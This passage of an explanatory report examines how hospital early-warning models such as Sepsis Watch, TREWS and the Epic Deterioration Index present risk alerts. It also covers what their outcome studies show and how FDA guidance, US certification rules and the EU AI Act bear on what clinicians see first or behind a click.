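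One physician said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, which test for infection, Sepsis Watch would call an hour later. His orders may have triggered the calls, since the model's inputs include actions that staff take when they suspect sepsis, such as measuring lactate and giving antibiotics. If so, he already suspected what the nurse was calling to tell him. A nurse who could see "Score rose after blood cultures were ordered" might not have phoned, or could have given him that reason at once. The contributing signal would have been useful to the nurse screening the alerts, even if the physician never saw it.

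After the interviews, the Duke team made the trend lines for predicted risk less prominent. This is surprising, because clinicians in the earlier interview studies had consistently asked to see change over time. But most of those clinicians were discussing prototypes, while the Duke nurses had used the system for months. Still, a trend in a model's score is different from a trend in a patient's breathing, so the change doesn't show that nurses don't want trends.

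In response to clinicians' feedback, the version of TREWS at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert, so clinicians had something to check in the record. But waiting uses up some of the warning time that makes a prediction valuable. Some Sepsis Watch nurses made the same trade-off informally by waiting for more results before they phoned.

The Epic Deterioration Index gives a score from 0 to 100 and lists the inputs that contributed to it. At Stanford, the instruction to meet and work through a checklist comes first, and the score and its contributors are mainly useful to someone who wants to know more. This order makes sense if the checklist helps staff find out why the patient is ill.

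The CONCERN system predicts deterioration from what nurses write and how they document their care. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that nurses often record concerns in places such as flowsheet comments, which colleagues rarely read. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have nothing as visible. CONCERN looks for signs that nurses are worried and shows them to the whole team.

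The value of CONCERN's first screen would therefore depend on who reads it. A physician may learn that a nurse has been worried since early morning. The nurse already knows that, and if she mistakes the score for independent confirmation of her concern, she counts her own judgment twice. The first screen should show her a label such as "based on nursing documentation".

### What the outcome studies compare

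Hospitals have evaluated several of these systems on real patients, but the comparisons were not about the display.

| System | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | Before and after launch | Compliance with the 3-hour treatment bundle doubled, according to Duke |
| TREWS | Alerts that staff acted on within 3 hours, and alerts nobody addressed | Deaths 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt action |
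| Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford | Patients on either side of the alert threshold | Escalations 10.4 points lower, no significant difference in deaths |
| COMPOSER | Deaths after launch, and a forecast of deaths without it | Deaths in sepsis 1.9 points lower |

The Sepsis Watch result comes from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report*, which gives no figures for the two periods and no comparison group. Before the launch, 50.9% of the emergency department's sepsis patients received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. The reported doubling must use a different measure or different patients, because twice 50.9% is more than 100%. Boussina and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that nobody had yet reported patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch.

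The TREWS figure, as summarised in the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, comes from a non-randomised study of more than 590,000 hospital encounters. Staff may leave alerts unaddressed when a department is overwhelmed, which could itself harm patients, or they may respond first to the patients who look most ill. The difference in deaths could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of responding promptly.

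COMPOSER's 1.9-point reduction in the sepsis death rate depends heavily on a statistical forecast. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell from 10.3% before the launch to 9.5% afterwards, a difference of 0.8 points. The 1.9-point figure compares 9.5% with the 11.4% that the researchers' model predicted without the alert. Deaths fell significantly at one of the two hospitals but not at the other.

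Randomised trials avoid some of these problems but are uncommon. Gallo and colleagues cite a systematic review that found only one trial of an early warning score that randomised individual patients, and transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly between its groups. Another review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found that three of 11 studies measured real-world outcomes. In one of the three, a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care.

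*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) also describes a cluster-randomised design. The planned outcomes included deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests and unexpected transfers to intensive care. This design is stronger than a before-and-after study because other changes at the hospital should affect both groups equally.

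Even so, all these evaluations test a model together with its alert, its training and the response it triggers. None of them changes only the display, so they can't show whether Sepsis Watch would do better with a percentage on its cards, or whether the Epic index would do worse without its list. Comparing TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model can't settle the question either. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* points out that the two systems differ in their training data, their definition of the outcome, the support they received and how much clinicians shaped the design.

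A hospital could run a fair test by giving every ward the same model, threshold and protocol, then randomly choosing which wards show the probability on the first screen. Randomising individual patients would work less well. Sendak and colleagues rejected a randomised design for Sepsis Watch partly because the same few trained nurses would have cared for both groups. A nurse who had seen "11%" beside one red card would remember it when the next card had no number. The software could also record how often staff open the second layer and for which patients.

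### Whether a click satisfies the rules

In the United States, the display can affect whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device. The law excludes clinical decision support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

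FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance on how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued earlier that month. According to the guidance, software for an urgent, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) compares the revised guidance with the 2022 version. The FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but kept its overall approach to software for those decisions. It still has not defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

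The FDA would almost certainly consider a deterioration alert a device. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts staff, and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to find signs of deterioration. The time window also matters. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device that needs oversight.

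The model used for the invented patient would therefore almost certainly count as a device, and no explanation could change that, whether on the first screen or behind a click. The Sepsis Watch team worked with regulatory officials to ensure that their system counted as decision support, not a diagnostic device. A hospital copying the system now would have to consider the FDA's sepsis example.

For less urgent software, the guidance is compatible with a layered display. It recommends avoiding information overload by prioritizing what matters most for the decision and "making additional detail available as appropriate". Some information still has to be available, even if it isn't shown first. In one example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because the clinician can't find out which key variables influenced its suggestions. The guidance also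 recommends that the output itself include relevant facts about the patient and mention missing or unexpected data, which is a reason to keep those on the first screen.

The FDA argues that over-reliance increases in urgent decisions, when people have no time to consider other information. That reasoning is useful even for software that is already a device. A vendor who says that a detailed explanation behind a click will protect a busy nurse from over-reliance assumes that she has time to read it.

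A separate federal rule requires companies that sell certified electronic health records to provide "source attributes" for predictive tools. These are standard facts about how a tool is built, tested and maintained. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 of them, and the California Attorney General (2026) compares them to a nutrition label. They include the tool's developer, funding source, intended use and unsuitable uses, along with descriptions of its training data.

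A plain-language description of the model can go behind a click. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users must be able to get it "via direct display, drill down, or link out". The description is the same for every patient, so a nurse doesn't need it with each alert. Duke's one-page "Model Facts" sheet for Sepsis Watch is a good example of the format. It gives the model's accuracy, warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, and states that the model provides no rationale for high scores.

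The rule doesn't require an explanation of an individual patient's score. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, proposes in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would end the requirement for this model information. This was still a proposal in August 2026. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the change to decision support would apply as soon as a final rule took effect. Hospitals would then have to ask vendors for the information themselves, as they already must for some facts. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* noted, for example, that Epic did not report how its index performed by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

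The European Union's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Article 13 requires these systems to come with clear instructions and to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of the risk of relying on it too much. Neither article specifies where on a screen the information must appear.

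Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the AI, if a decision based on its output significantly affects them. It covers listed uses, including emergency patient triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient in an emergency department might therefore have this right, but the invented patient on her surgical ward probably would not. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, so a printout of her bar chart would not be enough.

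| Rule | What must be available | Is a click enough? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion, urgent alert | The basis of the recommendation | No, and neither is the first screen |
| FDA's fourth criterion, less urgent software | The basis of the recommendation, including key variables and missing data | Probably for background detail |
| US certification rule | A plain-language description of the model | Yes |
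| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Output that users can interpret, with instructions | Probably for the instructions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | What staff need to interpret and override the output | Only if staff can open and use it in time |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the affected person | The screen alone is not enough |

### One patient, two readers

The ward nurse already knows the invented patient's respiratory rate and oxygen, because she entered them. Hiding the probability would therefore remove the only new information in the alert. A suitable first screen would be:

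The first screen might read, "She has an 11% risk of death or intensive care within 24 hours (ward average 2%). Her respiratory rate has risen from 18 to 26, and she is now on 4 litres of oxygen. Examine her and phone the surgical junior."

The values still belong on the first screen. They let the nurse catch a typing error, give her specifics to report on the phone call, and will be new to a colleague who has just started a shift. The ward average makes her less likely to read 11% as low. The bar chart, the baseline and the description of the model can go behind a click, because none of them would change what she does in the next five minutes.

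Showing a probability assumes that the hospital has checked the model's calibration locally. Until someone there has compared predictions with outcomes, "High risk on this ward" is a more honest label than 11%. A colour can also be enough for a nurse who receives one alert at a time, since the protocol requires the same visit at 11% and at 60%. A rapid response nurse who covers a whole hospital needs more than a colour. At the larger Brisbane hospital, which has about 410 alerts a day, she could get about 17 an hour and would have to decide which patients to see first.

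An intensive-care physician uses the same alert to make a different decision. Suppose she has one free bed and two patients flagged red, the invented patient at 11% and the man at 60%. If a precautionary transfer makes sense only above 25%, as in the earlier example, only the man qualifies. Because both patients are flagged red, the physician needs to see their probabilities on the first screen, preferably with the earlier values. If the invented patient's risk was 4% six hours ago, the physician may leave her on the ward but ask for an update in an hour.

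The physician also needs to know what the number predicts. The 11% is the risk of death or transfer to intensive care, so it is partly a forecast of what physicians like her will decide. She would be reasoning in a circle if she moved the patient because the model predicted a transfer. The label "death or transfer to intensive care" therefore has to stay next to the number, even on a small screen. A shorter label such as "risk of deterioration" would hide the circularity from the physician, who is the reader most likely to be misled by it.

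She has more use for the second layer than the nurse does. She may want to know whether a missing lactate result has lowered the estimate, or whether the score depends mainly on age, which wouldn't help her decide about the bed. She also has more training in interpreting such details, though the experiments give no evidence that this training keeps her from misreading a bar chart.

In many hospitals, the physician would hear about the patient from a nurse by phone, as emergency physicians do at Duke. The nurse can pass on only what is on her own screen. If it shows only a red card, the physician will have to choose between two patients whom the nurse can describe only as "high risk".
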